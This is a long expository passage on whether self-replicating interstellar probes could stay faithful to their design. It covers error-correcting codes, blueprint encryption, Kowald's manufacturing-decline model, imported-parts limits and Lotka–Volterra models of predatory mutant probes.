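Cells also correct errors in layers. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* gives the usual figures. The enzyme that copies DNA makes about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 letters. Its proofreading reduces that about a hundredfold, and a separate repair system then lowers the rate to between one in a billion and one in ten billion per cell division. This repair system has the same problem as a probe with only two copies of its blueprint, because a mismatch between the two DNA strands doesn't by itself show which is wrong. Bacteria solve the problem with chemical marks on the older strand. *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that survives extreme radiation, keeps four to ten copies of its whole genome.

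Ellery attributes the remaining errors to the energy that repair requires. A cell has to cut out and rebuild damaged DNA, whereas a computer only has to flip a bit. Once mutations are rare, a slightly better repair system also saves so few offspring that whether it spreads depends more on chance than on selection. A species that never mutated would also be unable to adapt when its surroundings changed.

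Organisms can also tolerate losing offspring. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) argues that biology achieved replication "by abandoning precision, determinism, and speed", which a probe cannot do because it must build specified equipment on schedule. If designers accepted mostly failed offspring, they would have "seeded a biosphere" and could no longer predict what it would become. A factory that builds nine probes in 5,000 years can tolerate far fewer failures than a bacterium that divides every hour.

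The French information theorist Gérard Battail thought genes and engineered codes differ less than they seem to. He suggested in *Does information theory explain biological evolution?* (1997) that genomes must contain nested error-correcting codes, and argued in *Error-correcting codes and genetics* that genes could not otherwise have lasted over geological time. Some genes that lay out the animal body have changed little in 540 million years. The usual explanation is that embryos with altered versions die, which requires no code. Researchers have reported DNA sequences that match the patterns of engineered codes, but this is much weaker evidence than finding machinery that uses such codes for repair.

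### Would perfect copying last?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *nature abhors an immutable replicator usually*, proposes that replicators keep mutating even when near-perfect copying is possible, because their parts have interests that conflict with those of the whole. On this view, even a tiny mutation rate should rise over time towards some stable optimum.

A commenter replied that error-correcting codes get around nature, because if a code doubles a message's length, more than half of the result must be corrupt before anything is lost. That is true when the machine knows which bits are missing. When it has to find the errors itself, such a code can guarantee repair of only about a quarter of the bits, which is still an enormous margin. The author conceded and called the chance of mutation "absolutely zero", a stronger claim than Shannon's theorem supports.

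The commenter has the better argument about random damage. A mutation rate can rise only if a mutation raises it, and in the seven-copy example one would probably never occur anywhere in the Galaxy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) makes a related argument about microscopic self-replicating machines. Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, was answering a claim that competition for limited resources always produces selection. He used an equation that George Price, a population geneticist, derived in the 1970s:

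change in average trait = covariance (relative fitness, trait)

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If every machine has the same trait, the covariance between that trait and reproduction is zero, no matter how intensely the machines compete. Yudkowsky wrote that for selection to build complex adaptations, there must be substantial variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, sustained through many generations with frequent births. Corporations compete, but a spin-off company resembles its parent too little to meet the inheritance condition. Accurately copied machines inherit their traits but vary too little.

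He also endorsed a proposal from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, to encrypt the replication instructions so that one flipped bit would scramble the whole decrypted copy. Each machine would decrypt a working copy to build from and pass the encrypted original to its offspring. A random error would then produce a dead machine instead of a slightly different one. One commenter asked why a simple checksum would not be enough. Another answered that a machine with a broken checking routine might still work, but one with a broken decryption routine could not read its instructions. This makes encryption a stronger safeguard than the checksum Wiley suggested.

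Ellery and Eiben draw a similar idea from experiments with Avida, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and evolve. A program there that can replicate still cannot evolve if every possible mutation stops it from replicating. They suggest that engineers might design machines with the same brittleness.

Brittleness and repair work well together if the designers encrypt the blueprint first and then add the error-correcting code to the encrypted text. The code then repairs almost all the damage, and any damage it misses is fatal. In the opposite order, decryption would turn a single flipped bit into more damage than the code could repair. Another commenter objected that constant decryption would put probes at a disadvantage against rivals that did without it, but the extra work is trivial for a probe that takes 500 years to build.

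A more serious objection in the comments was that Yudkowsky's conditions apply to complex adaptations, while a disaster may need only one step, the loss of the limit on replication. If one probe in 10^11 leaves three successors and the others leave two, Price's covariance is only about 5 × 10^-12. But the mutant's share grows by half in each generation, and its descendants would be as numerous as the rest after about 62 generations if both kept finding empty stars. A small covariance therefore does not protect against a mutant with a large advantage. Encryption handles this case if the fault arises in the stored blueprint, because the damage would scramble the other instructions too.

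### Failures that hit several copies together

All these numbers hold only if bits fail independently. Suppose one bit failure in a million belongs to an event that corrupts the same bit in most copies. In the exabyte example, 8,000 errors would then get through at each copying, and adding more copies would not help. To expect less than one such error in the whole Galaxy, the proportion would have to be below about one in 10^21. Nobody can establish by testing that a machine meets that standard.

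Shared failures could occur, for example, if every store used memory from the same faulty batch, or if a parent misread a bit once and wrote the wrong value into all seven of its offspring's stores. Designers can reduce this risk by using different kinds of memory, placing the stores in different parts of the craft, and copying each one separately. They can also arrange the bits in a different order in each store, so that one burst of damage does not hit the same part of the blueprint in every store. These measures bring the real figures closer to the calculated ones, but the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

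Experience with triple redundancy justifies some caution. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* cites a 2005 study by Luca Sterpone and Massimo Violante of chips whose wiring depends on the contents of a memory. They protected the circuits by building each one three times and taking a vote. Up to 13 per cent of radiation hits on single bits could still get past the protection, because they altered the memory that defined the circuits and the voter. The result applies to one type of chip, not to stored data, but 13 per cent is many orders of magnitude higher than one in 10^21.

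### Who checks the checker?

A repair program runs on hardware that can also fail, and so does any second program added to check it. In work published in 1956, von Neumann addressed this problem by replacing each unreliable component with many, and the single voter that would combine their outputs with many voters, so that no single part could spoil the result.

*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* gives a simplified formula in which each layer of voting turns an error rate ε into *c*ε^2, where *c* is a constant that depends on the circuit. If *c* is 3 and each component fails once in 100 operations, one layer reduces the rate to 3 in 10,000, two layers to about 3 in 10 million, and three to about 2 in 10 trillion. The rate falls only if *c*ε is below 1. Above that, extra layers add more faults than they remove. The regress therefore ends if the parts are good enough at the start and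 fail independently.

A faulty checker can still do lasting harm by writing wrong bits into the blueprint. The hardware fault would disappear in the next generation, because offspring build their checkers from the blueprint, but the wrong bits would remain. The danger is greatest if the probe decodes the blueprint and calculates new check bits for each offspring, because these would match the damaged text and no later check would find the error. It is safer to copy the encoded text and its original check bits without interpreting them, as von Neumann's copier does with the blueprint.

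### Mistakes in the original

Error correction preserves whatever the builders wrote, including their mistakes. If the first blueprint contains a faulty reproductive limit, all 100 billion probes will have the same fault, and comparing them will not reveal it. Ellery and Eiben propose five copies of each gene, by analogy with the Space Shuttle's five computers. But the Shuttle's fifth computer ran software written by a separate team, so that one programming mistake could not disable all five. Five copies of one blueprint lack that protection, so a probe would need independently written programs for its critical functions. Even then, separate teams may misunderstand a problem in the same way.

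Such a mistake might arise in Ellery's design for limiting replication. The probe carries a physical tail of blank memory cells and removes one each time it reproduces, which limits the number of generations. Ellery points out that allowing two offspring per generation requires an additional counting mechanism, and that a malfunction there could lead to uncontrolled replication, which he compares to cancer. An error-correcting code can keep the number two intact in memory, but it doesn't ensure that the mechanism stops at two. His backup is a program that disables the machine's control circuits if it starts on a third offspring, and the builders would have to get that program right as well.

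Perfect copying also prevents evolution from ever undoing a bad design. The LessWrong author found this terrifying in the case of a badly designed artificial intelligence that spread through the universe, because its copies would never evolve into anything better.

### Mutants that lose their error correction

The instructions for error correction are part of the blueprint, so a mutation could disable them. The affected lineage would then accumulate further mutations much faster than the others. Similarly, Ellery notes that the evolution of cancers favours cells that have lost their DNA repair. In Richard Lenski's long-running laboratory experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, six evolved much higher mutation rates. Although losing repair is not useful in itself, it spreads because a cell with many mutations is more likely to acquire a helpful one, and its descendants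 inherit the defect along with the improvement.

Whether a probe could follow the same path depends on its memory. In the exabyte example, a lineage that lost all its error correction would make eight billion errors at the next copying and die out at once. With Freitas's shorter blueprint and a much better memory that makes one error in 10^14 bits, about nine in ten uncorrected copies would be perfect, and most of the rest would contain a single error. That lineage could survive for a long time and steadily produce variants. Better hardware makes errors rarer, but it also lets a lineage survive the loss of error correction, which the builders may not have expected.

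Encryption would block this route too, because the tenth copy would be a dead probe and not a variant. To evolve, a lineage would have to lose its error correction and acquire an unencrypted blueprint and a program that can use it. Random damage would almost never do that, though a probe intelligent enough to understand its own program could do it on purpose.

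## Manufacturing errors that build up although the blueprint is intact

A line of probes could copy its blueprint perfectly over many generations and still lose the ability to build what it describes. Each probe cuts, welds and measures with tools that its parent made, and slightly inaccurate tools may make the next set less accurate. Error-correcting codes do not help, because the blueprint contains no errors. Axel Kowald, a biologist who studies ageing, proposed that this build-up of manufacturing errors explains why nobody has found a probe in the Solar System. He adapted the idea from a theory about why cells age.

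### Ribosomes that build ribosomes

Cells make proteins with ribosomes, large molecular machines that read a copy of a gene and join amino acids in the order it specifies. Ribosomes are partly protein themselves, so they make parts for new ribosomes. In *The Maintenance of the Accuracy of Protein Synthesis* (1963), the chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out that mistakes could therefore build up. A ribosome that makes mistakes produces faulty ribosomal proteins, the new ribosomes make more mistakes, and eventually the cell cannot make working proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe too, but unlike the losses above Eigen's threshold, it leaves the genes intact.

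Errors do not necessarily keep growing, as Orgel acknowledged in his 1970 correction. Kowald recounts that Hoffmann in 1974, and Kirkwood and Holliday in 1975, modelled the process and found a threshold of accuracy. The error rate settles at a steady level if accuracy is above the threshold; otherwise each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last until protein production collapses.

A simplified example with machine tools shows how errors can either level off or keep growing. Suppose that building a tool adds one micrometre of inaccuracy, and that the new tool also inherits half of its parent's inaccuracy. Starting from a perfect tool, successive generations are off by 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 micrometres, and no generation reaches 2. If the new tool instead inherits 110 per cent of its parent's inaccuracy, the figures are 1, 2.1 and 3.31, and after 50 generations the tools are off by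 more than a millimetre. If *r* is the inaccuracy that each generation adds and *a* is the multiple of the parent's inaccuracy that it inherits, the total approaches *r*/(1 − *a*) when *a* is less than 1 and grows without limit otherwise.

Living cells are on the safe side of the threshold, although their ribosomes are not especially accurate. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives an average of one error per 10,000 amino acids, which is 10,000 times the error rate of DNA replication. A bacterial ribosome contains about 7,000 amino acids, so at that rate roughly half of all ribosomes would have at least one wrong amino acid, yet bacteria have kept dividing for billions of years.

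The theory has done badly as an explanation of ageing. It predicts that old cells make more faulty proteins than young ones, but a large body of experiments on many organisms has failed to find this, according to *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*. Some studies of mammalian cells in culture did find more errors with age, and mice with error-prone ribosomes age early, so accuracy does matter to health. But these mice still grow up before ageing early, so their error level is probably higher but steady, rather than continually rising.

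### Kowald's model

Kowald (2015), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, applied the idea to probes. Kowald reasoned that a large asteroid would suit a probe because it offers plenty of building material without strong gravity or an atmosphere. NASA's Dawn spacecraft had recently reached Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, and found nothing artificial there. The bright spots that had attracted attention were most likely ice and salt.

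He called his mathematics a toy model, because nobody knows enough about self-replicating machines to write a realistic one. It starts with the functional status of a probe, *S*, after *n* generations:

*S*(*n*) = *q*^*n*

The quality parameter *q* is the share of function that survives each replication. Kowald set it at 0.95, so that each generation works 5 per cent less well than its parent. A worse probe also takes longer to replicate, and one whose function falls to a critical level, *S*_d, cannot replicate at all:

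*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d)

Here *T* is the replication time in years and *k* sets the overall speed. Kowald chose 0.1 for *S*_d and 425 for *k*, which makes the first replication take 425/(0.95 − 0.1), or 500 years. He placed the stars 5 light years apart and had the probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, so every flight adds another 500 years.

The probes take 29,000 years to spread across the first 100 light years and 114,000 to spread across the next 100. A single replication takes about 15,000 years in the 40th generation and about 91,000 in the 44th, which is 220 light years from home. The 45th generation would fall just below the critical level, so the expansion stops before reaching 225 light years. Probes that did not deteriorate would cover that distance in 45,000 years.

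The halting distance depends almost entirely on *q*. A lineage fails after ln(*S*_d)/ln(*q*) generations, and the halting distance is that number multiplied by 5 light years.

| Quality parameter *q* | Loss per generation | Generations before failure | Limit of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 per cent | about 45 | about 225 light years |
| 0.99 | 1 per cent | about 230 | about 1,150 light years |
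| 0.999 | 0.1 per cent | about 2,300 | about 11,500 light years |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 per cent | about 23,000 | about 115,000 light years |

The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a loss of 0.01 per cent per generation would not stop the probes from filling it. They would slow down on the way and take about 63 million years to cross it instead of 20 million, which is still short compared with the Galaxy's age. Kowald picked 5 per cent as an illustration, and any reason to prefer it to 0.01 per cent has to come from his argument about the designers, not from the model.

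### Why designers might choose imprecise probes

Kowald conceded that engineers could build a probe that never suffers an error catastrophe, just as cells avoid one, but argued that nobody would want to pay for it.

He expected self-replicating probes to develop gradually from industry. A species might start with remotely controlled machines that build a moon base, move on to autonomous asteroid miners, and then make miners that turn ore into machine parts on the spot. It could send such machines to nearby stars to build telescopes or military early-warning stations. Making them replicate would then take little more than giving them their own blueprints.

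The benefits shrink with distance, however. A star 200 light years away poses less of a military threat than a near one, and scientists learn less from each new system as the number they have studied grows. Even perfect probes would need 40,000 years to reach such a star. Kowald compared this travel time with lifespans. The longest-lived animals reach 100 to 200 years, and he estimated that people who did not age would live about 1,000 years on average before an accident or disease killed them. He took a few millennia as a generous upper limit for individuals of any intelligent species, and assumed that designers prefer results they will live to see.

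Such designers want fast replication, and Kowald argued that speed and accuracy conflict. If manufacture is too inaccurate, the probe cannot build a working copy, so replication time is infinite. Very accurate manufacture is also slow, because the probe rejects more parts and has to build extra inspection equipment and more complicated machines. The fastest design lies in between. Kowald argued that its accuracy is below the threshold needed to avoid an error catastrophe, because a designer just above that threshold could save time by relaxing the standards a little. Designers might accept a slightly slower probe that lasts for more generations, but they would stop short of unlimited replication. He concluded that the Galaxy could contain many civilisations, each at the centre of a small sphere of probes.

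Kowald's numbers support part of this. A designer with 5,000 years to live would see a line of probes reach only its fourth star, 20 light years away, and those probes would have lost less than a fifth of their function. But the advantage of imprecision is temporary. Probes that never deteriorated and took 900 years to replicate, almost twice as long as Kowald's, would reach a distance of 100 light years in 28,000 years, about 1,000 years before his.

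The claim that the fastest design lies below the threshold rests on a sketched curve without numbers. Accuracy might save more time than it takes, even within a single replication. In Freitas's design, the kit that lands on a moon grows nearly 800-fold, or almost ten doublings, before the factory builds a probe. If new robots build the next robots at each doubling, the first copy could come after ten generations of machines, and careless work early on would slow everything that followed. Even a designer interested only in the nearest star would then need precise tools.

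Kowald's claim about motives, like Sagan and Newman's claim about prudence, has to hold for every civilisation. It could fail for designers who care about what happens after their deaths, or for artificial minds with no natural lifespan. Kowald also measured a star's value by its distance from the home world, which makes sense if the probes, as he assumed, "never change their minds or question their mission". A probe intelligent enough to have its own aims might care more about the distance to the next star, which is always 5 light years.

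### Whether precision has to decline

The toy model assumes the decline it is supposed to illustrate. Any value of *q* below 1 eventually leads to collapse, as Kowald acknowledged. In the biological models that inspired him, errors can either level off or keep growing, but his formula allows only the second outcome. If the probes' function instead fell from 1 to 0.6 and stayed there, each replication would take 850 years, and the probes could cross the Galaxy in about 27 million years.

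One physical reason to expect the decline to level off is that a tool can be more accurate than the tools that made it. In the nineteenth century, machinists learned to make very flat plates by rubbing three of them against one another in pairs. Two plates can fit together perfectly if one bulges where the other is hollow, but three can all fit one another only if they are flat, so the method needs no flat original. A probe could also check its length measurements against the wavelength of light that a particular kind of atom emits, which is the same at every star and does not change with use. Such methods keep the inherited part of the inaccuracy small, which stops errors from building up without limit.

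Industrial history supports the same conclusion, since each generation of lathes and other machines helped to build more accurate ones. However, people supplied the judgement and many of the instruments, whereas probes would have to do everything themselves for thousands of generations.

In 2022, Ellery replied to Kowald by describing the error catastrophe as an accumulation of mutations and proposing error-correcting codes to prevent it. This misses Kowald's point that the decline happens without a single bit changing. In 2025, Ellery added that precision measurement and calibration could maintain manufacturing quality over the generations. This does address Kowald's argument, but Ellery did not estimate how precise the measurements would have to be, and he cited only a popular history of precision engineering.

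Kowald's model also gives every probe in a generation the same quality, so selection has no differences to act on. In practice accuracy would differ between lineages, because some blueprints might call for more inspections or tighter tolerances, either because different civilisations wrote them or because a mutation changed them. Lineages with *q* at 0.95 would disappear within 225 light years, while any lineage with *q* at 0.99 could travel five times as far. An observer a thousand light years from the launch sites would see only the more accurate type, however rare it had been at the start.

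Selection could slow the loss of function even among probes with identical blueprints. Suppose a factory builds nine copies that average 95 per cent of its own function, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the nine would reach about 102 per cent. A copy could outperform its parent if some of its errors cancelled others. If the best copy in each generation founded the next, the lineage would not deteriorate. This works only if quality varies that much and the better copies are the ones that reproduce. A probe could arrange the latter by inspecting its offspring and choosing among them.

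### Random losses

Probes would also fail for reasons unrelated to their ancestry, such as hitting a dust grain at high speed or landing where they cannot find enough metal. If the chance of such an accident stays the same in every generation, the expansion continues as long as each probe leaves, on average, more than one descendant that reproduces.

A factory that builds nine probes meets this condition if more than one in nine succeeds. Suppose one in five does, so that each factory has 1.8 successors on average. The line from a single founding probe would still have a little over one chance in five of dying out, usually because the first few probes fail by chance. With five founders, the chance that all five lines die out is about 1 in 2,200. These figures assume that the probes can find unoccupied stars.

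Building more copies therefore protects well against random losses, but it does not prevent the decline in Kowald's model. All the probes in his 45th generation are below the critical level, no matter how many there are.

In *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, Stephen Ashworth (2022) examined the claim that probes must fail after a certain number of generations. He considered likely growth rates, propulsion methods, the size of the first industrial base at each star, and the motives of both the launching civilisation and the machines. He concluded that self-replicating probes are a natural consequence of interstellar exploration and may spread freely through the Galaxy if the initial conditions are favourable. He thought the absence of probes in the Solar System limits how common industrial civilisations can be but does not rule out one or a very few.

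The philosopher Kent Peacock (2018) was more pessimistic about survival. His *Fermi and Lotka* starts from Alfred Lotka's 1926 finding that the number of scientists who publish *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². Peacock argued that similar laws describe golf victories and the survival of companies, and suggested that the share of species surviving *n* deadly threats might fall in the same way. He thought probes would face the same limit, but said the idea needed more study.

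Probes that multiply could keep increasing in number even if their survival followed Lotka's law, under which about 60 per cent of authors publish one paper and the share with *n* papers is 0.6/*n*². Suppose one probe's descendants would double in number each generation without accidents, but only a share of 0.6/*n*² survives to generation *n*. After 20 generations, about 1,600 probes remain, and the number keeps growing because doubling outpaces any inverse power. Only a threat that struck most of the probes at once, such as a flaw in their common design, could reverse this growth.

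### A metallurgist's doubts

Kowald assumed that the first probe works, but Marinko (2026) questioned this in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*. Marinko, who spent his career in industrial process engineering, thinks the hardest part is mining local material and building a copy, a step that other writers cover in one sentence.

Industries on Earth use gravity, water and air to separate useful minerals from waste, and asteroids have almost none of these. Magnetic and electrostatic separation might replace these methods, but nobody has demonstrated either in space at industrial scale, and both work poorly on the fine, clinging dust that covers asteroids. Furnaces are also a problem because they need linings that withstand heat and chemical attack, and making those linings requires a furnace that is already lined.

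He considered closure harder still. Closure is the fraction of its own parts that a self-replicating system can make. According to Marinko, a 1980 NASA study of a self-replicating factory assumed 90 to 96 per cent closure, with the remaining parts, known as vitamins, coming from home. These are the hardest to make, and include computer chips, precision bearings, sensors and the insulation on wires. A probe at another star cannot order more, so it has to carry a supply.

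A 100-tonne kit with 96 per cent closure needs 4 tonnes of imported parts for every copy, so a stock of 1,000 tonnes would be enough for 250 copies. A population that doubled each generation would use up that stock in about seven generations. Placing a copy at each of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars would take 400 billion tonnes of parts from home. As with Kowald's limit, faster replication does not overcome this one, but it depends on the total number of copies rather than the generation depth.

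Marinko's last worry was ageing during the flight. Engineers have no experience of machines running in deep space for much longer than the Voyager spacecraft, which have lasted about 50 years because they have backup systems and controllers switched off instruments. Over thousands of years, radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly deform, and tin and zinc grow fine whiskers that can cause short circuits. The repair equipment ages too. Longer hops between stars would make ageing a worse problem.

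Three days later, Marinko responded on Centauri Dreams to solutions his readers had offered. One reader had pointed out that some meteorites are 3 to 5 per cent organic material, so a probe could find carbon for plastics. Marinko agreed that carbon is plentiful but said the probe would still have to concentrate it. Others suggested using magnetic fields to suspend metal while it melts, so that the furnace needs no lining. He accepted this for nickel-iron, which asteroids contain as ready-made metal, but extracting metal from oxides still requires a hot, closed container. He also accepted a reader's estimate that the lining problem might take a decade or two of research, but he had no solution for computer chips.

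Readers also suggested building crude tools first and using them to make better ones, as humans did. Randy Chung calculated that a factory growing by 1 per cent a day would double in 70 days. Marinko replied that humans improved their tools on a planet with concentrated ores, water and air. He added that a factory able to make 99 per cent of itself would stop doubling when the imported 1 per cent ran out. Alex Tolley, another reader, proposed a factory ship that travels from star to star building probes that do not replicate. Marinko liked the idea but pointed out that the ship's stock of imported parts would still limit how many probes it could build.

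His comments on steel show how faults could arise in parts made from a perfect blueprint. Oxide particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across can start cracks in a bearing under constant load. On Earth, steelmakers work hard to keep them out. In weak gravity, molten steel and rock may not separate properly and could freeze together. A probe that used such steel might pass an inspection of its dimensions but fail years later.

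One reader objected that these difficulties reflect present human technology, and that a civilisation able to send probes between stars would have overcome them. The reader may be right. Marinko did not claim that physics forbids self-replicating probes, and he asked critics for a complete process plan for turning raw rock into finished parts. He has since started one himself, called Project Hephaistos, which will list every component that a probe cannot make, along with its mass. Nobody yet knows how long that list would be. A probe that ran short of those components could find them ready-made in another probe.

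## Mutants that prey on other probes

A finished probe would be the best source of material in any planetary system, because its metal is already refined and its chips and bearings are already made. A mutant that took other probes apart could skip centuries of mining. Chyba and Hand (2005), in *Astrobiology*, a review of research on life in the universe, asked why self-replicating probes should not evolve to prey on one another, an idea they credited to the biologist S. R. Palumbi.

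Chyba and Hand imagined a food chain of probes in which, by the standard equations of ecology, predation would slow the population's growth and therefore its spread through the Galaxy. Others have since treated predators as a possible reason why no probes have reached us, but Chyba and Hand claimed only a slowdown. They complained that writers on galactic colonisation relied too much on exponential reproduction and gave their machines fixed behaviour, forgetting that evolving things change to suit their immediate needs. They also doubted that anyone could confidently choose the numbers for a model of such an ecology.

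A probe already has most of the equipment it would need to prey on other probes. Its robots find metal-rich objects, break them up and feed the pieces to a factory. Its program must include a rule against doing this to other probes, and a single mutation that removed the rule, or made the probe fail to recognise its relatives, might be enough to make it a predator. Encrypting the blueprint would guard against such a mutation as it does against others.

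### Predators and prey on a network of stars

The equations that Chyba and Hand had in mind go back to the 1920s, when Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked them out separately. In the simplest version, *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators:

rate of change of *x* = *ax* − *bxy*

rate of change of *y* = *dxy* − *cy*

Prey multiply at the rate *a*, and predators die at the rate *c*. Meetings between the two, represented by the product *xy*, remove prey at the rate *bxy* and add predators at the rate *dxy*. When prey are plentiful, the predators multiply and eat most of them. The predators then starve, and the prey recover. Averaged over a cycle, the number of prey is *c*/*d* and the number of predators is *a*/*b*.

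Ellery uses these cycles to answer the predator argument. He thinks error-correcting codes would prevent an arms race between predator and prey probes, but says that even if one started, the two populations would oscillate and neither would die out. He gives the period as 2π times the square root of the product of the two populations' characteristic times. If prey multiply at a rate of 1 and predators die at a rate of 0.2, those times are 1 and 5, and a cycle takes about 14 units of time.

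The equations allow fractions of a probe, so a population can recover in them from numbers at which real probes would be extinct. If the prey peak at ten times their average number, they fall at the bottom of the cycle to about 1/2,200 of the average. A galaxy-wide population of billions would survive that, but a dozen probes around one star would not, and their predators would then starve. Carl Huffaker saw this happen in the 1950s with plant-eating mites and predatory mites that he kept on oranges in his laboratory. In small, simple arrangements, the predators ate all the prey and then died out. When he used more oranges and put barriers between them, prey could reach fresh fruit before the predators found it, and the two species lasted through three cycles.

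A model of predator probes should therefore include many stars. Duncan Forgan, whose earlier simulation with Nicholson had assumed perfect copying, built one in 2019. He applied Lotka–Volterra-type equations to probes moving through a network of stars, so that prey wiped out in one system could return from another. Some settings produced the familiar cycles in predator and prey numbers, and others produced steady populations. Forgan told the space news website Universe Today that the "total probe population can stay very high, even with predators present". This seemed to hold however heavily the predators fed and however the probes moved about the Galaxy.

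In the one-star equations, by contrast, the average number of prey falls as predators become greedier (as *d* rises). Forgan's result is evidence against the idea that predators explain why we don't see any probes. It is weaker evidence about whether the prey would still be the probes that the builders designed, because a high total can include any mixture of types.

### Can predators catch the frontier?

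Wiley had already raised a different objection to the proposal. He accepted that predators on Earth can reduce the numbers of their prey, but pointed out that they do so by catching them. Unlike animals, probes would spend nearly their whole lives travelling outward from one point at top speed. One probe could hardly catch another between the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so attacks would happen only inside planetary systems, where the prey stop to build copies. But predators would also have to stop to build copies, so the prey's stops would give them no advantage.

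Wiley compared the probes' expansion to a bacterial culture growing in a dish. The original probes form a disc that spreads from the home world, and the first predator starts a second disc somewhere inside the first. If both grow at the same speed, the second is always smaller and never overtakes the first. Predators that stopped less often to replicate could gain ground, but he argued that they would do so in only one direction, while the prey escaped in all the others.

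He conceded that, because the Galaxy has an edge, perfectly lethal predators facing defenceless prey would eventually catch all of it, though only after most of the exploring was over. He also conceded that predators that arose near the frontier could cut off the region beyond it, leaving what he called a predator shadow, where that civilisation's probes never arrive. If enough separate mutations happened all around the home world, the shadows would join up and confine the expansion completely.

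Wiley thought this would not save Chyba and Hand's argument. If many civilisations launched probes, their confined regions might overlap and fill the Galaxy, and if predators left only shadows of unvisited space behind them, a handful of civilisations would be enough. He also thought engineers could make such mutations too rare for predators to surround any civilisation, for the reasons he gave when he compared runaway probes with cancer. The second reply is stronger, because the first works only if civilisations are common.

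The pursuit argument depends on predators and prey moving at the same speed. This is doubtful because predators save time by using finished parts. With Freitas's figure of 1,000 years from landing to first copy, and a flight of about 42 years to cover 5 light years at 12 per cent of the speed of light, the frontier advances 5 light years about every 1,042 years. If a predator could launch its first copy after 500 years by dismantling the factory it finds, it would cover the same distance in about 542 years, nearly twice as fast.

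If such a predator appeared 1,000 light years behind the frontier, its descendants would catch up in about 226,000 years, by which time the frontier would have moved about another 1,100 light years. The predators would also spread in every direction, so prey on the far side of the home world would escape only if they reached the edge of the Galaxy first. The predators could therefore catch all the prey if the mutation happened early, but might catch very little if it happened late. The 500-year saving is a guess, but any saving would let the predators' disc overtake the prey's, contrary to Wiley's rule that it never can.

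Prey have advantages that neither side of this argument considers. A probe under attack could send a radio warning to a neighbour 5 light years away, which would arrive 37 years before a predator that left at the same moment. A factory with thousands of tonnes of machinery might do a lot to prepare in that time. Wiley asked why anyone should assume the prey are defenceless, but nobody has modelled prey that can fight back or flee.

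### When mutants also mine asteroids

In the classic equations predators eat nothing but prey, so they can never outlast them. A mutant probe would probably keep its ability to build copies from raw rock. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka–Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, added this ability, along with a steady supply of new mutants. With *x* as the number of original probes and *y* as the number of mutants, their equations are:

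rate of change of *x* = *ax* − *bxy* − *Bx*

rate of change of *y* = *dxy* − *cy* + *Ay* + *Bx*

| Term | Meaning | Value of the constant |
|---|---|---|
| *ax* | Originals build copies of themselves from raw material | *a* = 1 |
| *bxy* | Mutants consume originals | *b* = 0.5 |
| *Bx* | Originals turn into mutants by mutation | *B* = 0.01 |
| *dxy* | Mutants build copies from the originals they consume | *d* = 0.1 |
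| *cy* | Mutants fail or wear out | *c* = 0.2 |
| *Ay* | Mutants build copies from raw material | *A* = 0.95 |

Mutants get one new probe for every five originals they eat (the ratio of *d* to *b*), so predation is a wasteful way to multiply. The *Ay* term decides the outcome. Mutants gain 0.95 from mining and lose 0.2 from wear, so they grow at a rate of 0.75 even if they never find an original. Originals grow at 0.99 (1 from copying, less 0.01 lost to mutation) but lose 0.5 for each unit of mutants, so they decline once *y* passes 1.98. Nothing then reverses the decline, because the mutants keep multiplying even without originals to eat.

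With one original and no mutants at the start, the number of originals rises to about 15 after a little more than three units of time. By the fifth unit it has fallen to less than a hundredth of its starting value, while the number of mutants has reached about 21 and is still growing exponentially. Chen, Ni and Ong concluded that mutants would drive the originals extinct and spread through the Galaxy in their place. On this account, predators explain the absence of probes even less well than earlier work had suggested, because they would fill the Galaxy themselves.

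This paper supports the conclusion Ellery cites it for, that predators do not resolve the Fermi paradox, but it contradicts his comment that predator–prey dynamics produce oscillation and not extinction. That comment holds for predators that depend on their prey. In the 2022 equations, originals and mutants can coexist only if *A* is smaller than *c*, meaning mutants wear out faster than they can replace themselves by mining. With *A* at zero, the two populations oscillate and slowly settle at about 1.9 originals and 2.0 mutants. At the published values, *A* is almost five times *c*, so the two cannot coexist.

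### Testing the result

Chen, Ni and Ong's mutants replace the originals only because they prey on them. Without predation (*b* and *d* both zero), the originals would grow at 0.99 and the mutants at 0.75, not counting mutants added by new mutations, and the mutants would level off at about 4 per cent of all probes. It therefore matters whether the model treats predation realistically.

The model assumes that every mutant can reach every original. Each mutant consumes 0.5*x* originals per unit of time, where *x* is the number of originals, so one mutant among a billion originals would destroy 500 million of them in one unit. The originals start to decline once the number of mutants, *y*, exceeds 1.98, however many originals there are. The units of *x* and *y* are not specified, so 1.98 could mean two probes or two million, but the threshold does not rise with the prey population.

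The time scale is just as odd. When *a* is 1, one unit of time in the equations is the time the originals take to multiply about 2.7-fold. Freitas's factories, which make a first copy after 1,000 years and another every 500, would do that in roughly 1,000 years. The equations would therefore let mutants exterminate the originals throughout the Galaxy in a few thousand years, although light takes 100,000 years to cross it.

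A limit on how fast each mutant can consume originals can change the result. Suppose a mutant can consume at most 0.4 originals per unit of time, however many are around, and everything else stays the same. The originals then survive and keep growing, at a rate of 0.96, and the mutants settle at about 7 per cent of the total. If the limit is above about 0.5, or one original every two units of time, the mutants eventually take over, as in the original model, though it takes longer. With a unit of roughly 1,000 years, a mutant would have to destroy about one original every 2,000 years for this to happen, which does not look difficult for a machine that can build a factory in 500.

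| Version of the model | Originals | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Published values | die out | grow without limit |
| No predation | grow at 0.99 | about 4 per cent of the total |
| Mutants cannot use raw material (*A* = 0) | settle at about 1.9 | settle at about 2.0 |
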